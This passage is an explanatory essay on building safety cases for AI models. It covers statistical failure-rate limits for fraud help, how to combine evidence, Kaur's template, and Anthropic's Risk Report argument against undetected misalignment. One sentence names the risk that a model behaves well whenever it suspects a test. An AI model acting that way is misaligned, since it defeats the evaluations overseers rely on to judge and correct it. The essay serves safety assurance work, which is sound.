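Each assumption behind a limit needs its own support, and much of that support doesn't come from sampling. Release records can show that customers receive the version the laboratory tested. An analysis of the product's restrictions might justify the ratio of 10. Reviewers might still think there is a one in five chance that the true ratio is higher. If it is, the calculation may not support the deployment limit, however many prompts the laboratory tests.

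The argument also has to connect the failure rate to harm. If the assistant receives 10,000 fraud requests a month, a failure rate of 1.25% would mean it gives usable help with 125 of them. How much that matters depends on what fraudsters can already do without the assistant and how quickly the laboratory closes their accounts. Fraud investigators' judgment is better evidence on this than results from a larger batch of prompts.

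Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. The evidence for this claim comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training processes behind the current models, and the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line of evidence alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four. This stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four would not all be wrong for the same reason. They could share a weakness if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and Anthropic lists underestimating models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its argument.

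Statistical limits are easier to combine, because the developer can divide the allowed error among them. If each of ten limits has 99.5% confidence, all ten hold at once with at least 95% confidence.

No comparable rule covers mixed evidence. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each source of evidence could change the odds of the system being unsafe. A safety case would then be unsound if it claimed more confidence than all its sources together could provide. But Kaur has worked this out only for test results, has no method for adding up different kinds of evidence, and doubts whether the idea would work in real safety cases.

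Few people would accept limits of 1.25% and 9.5% if the harm were help with a biological weapon instead of fraud. When a failure may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, a developer using Kaur's template states that a batch with no failures can't certify that category and names the other evidence it is relying on. That evidence could include trials that measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, or studies of the model's internal workings.
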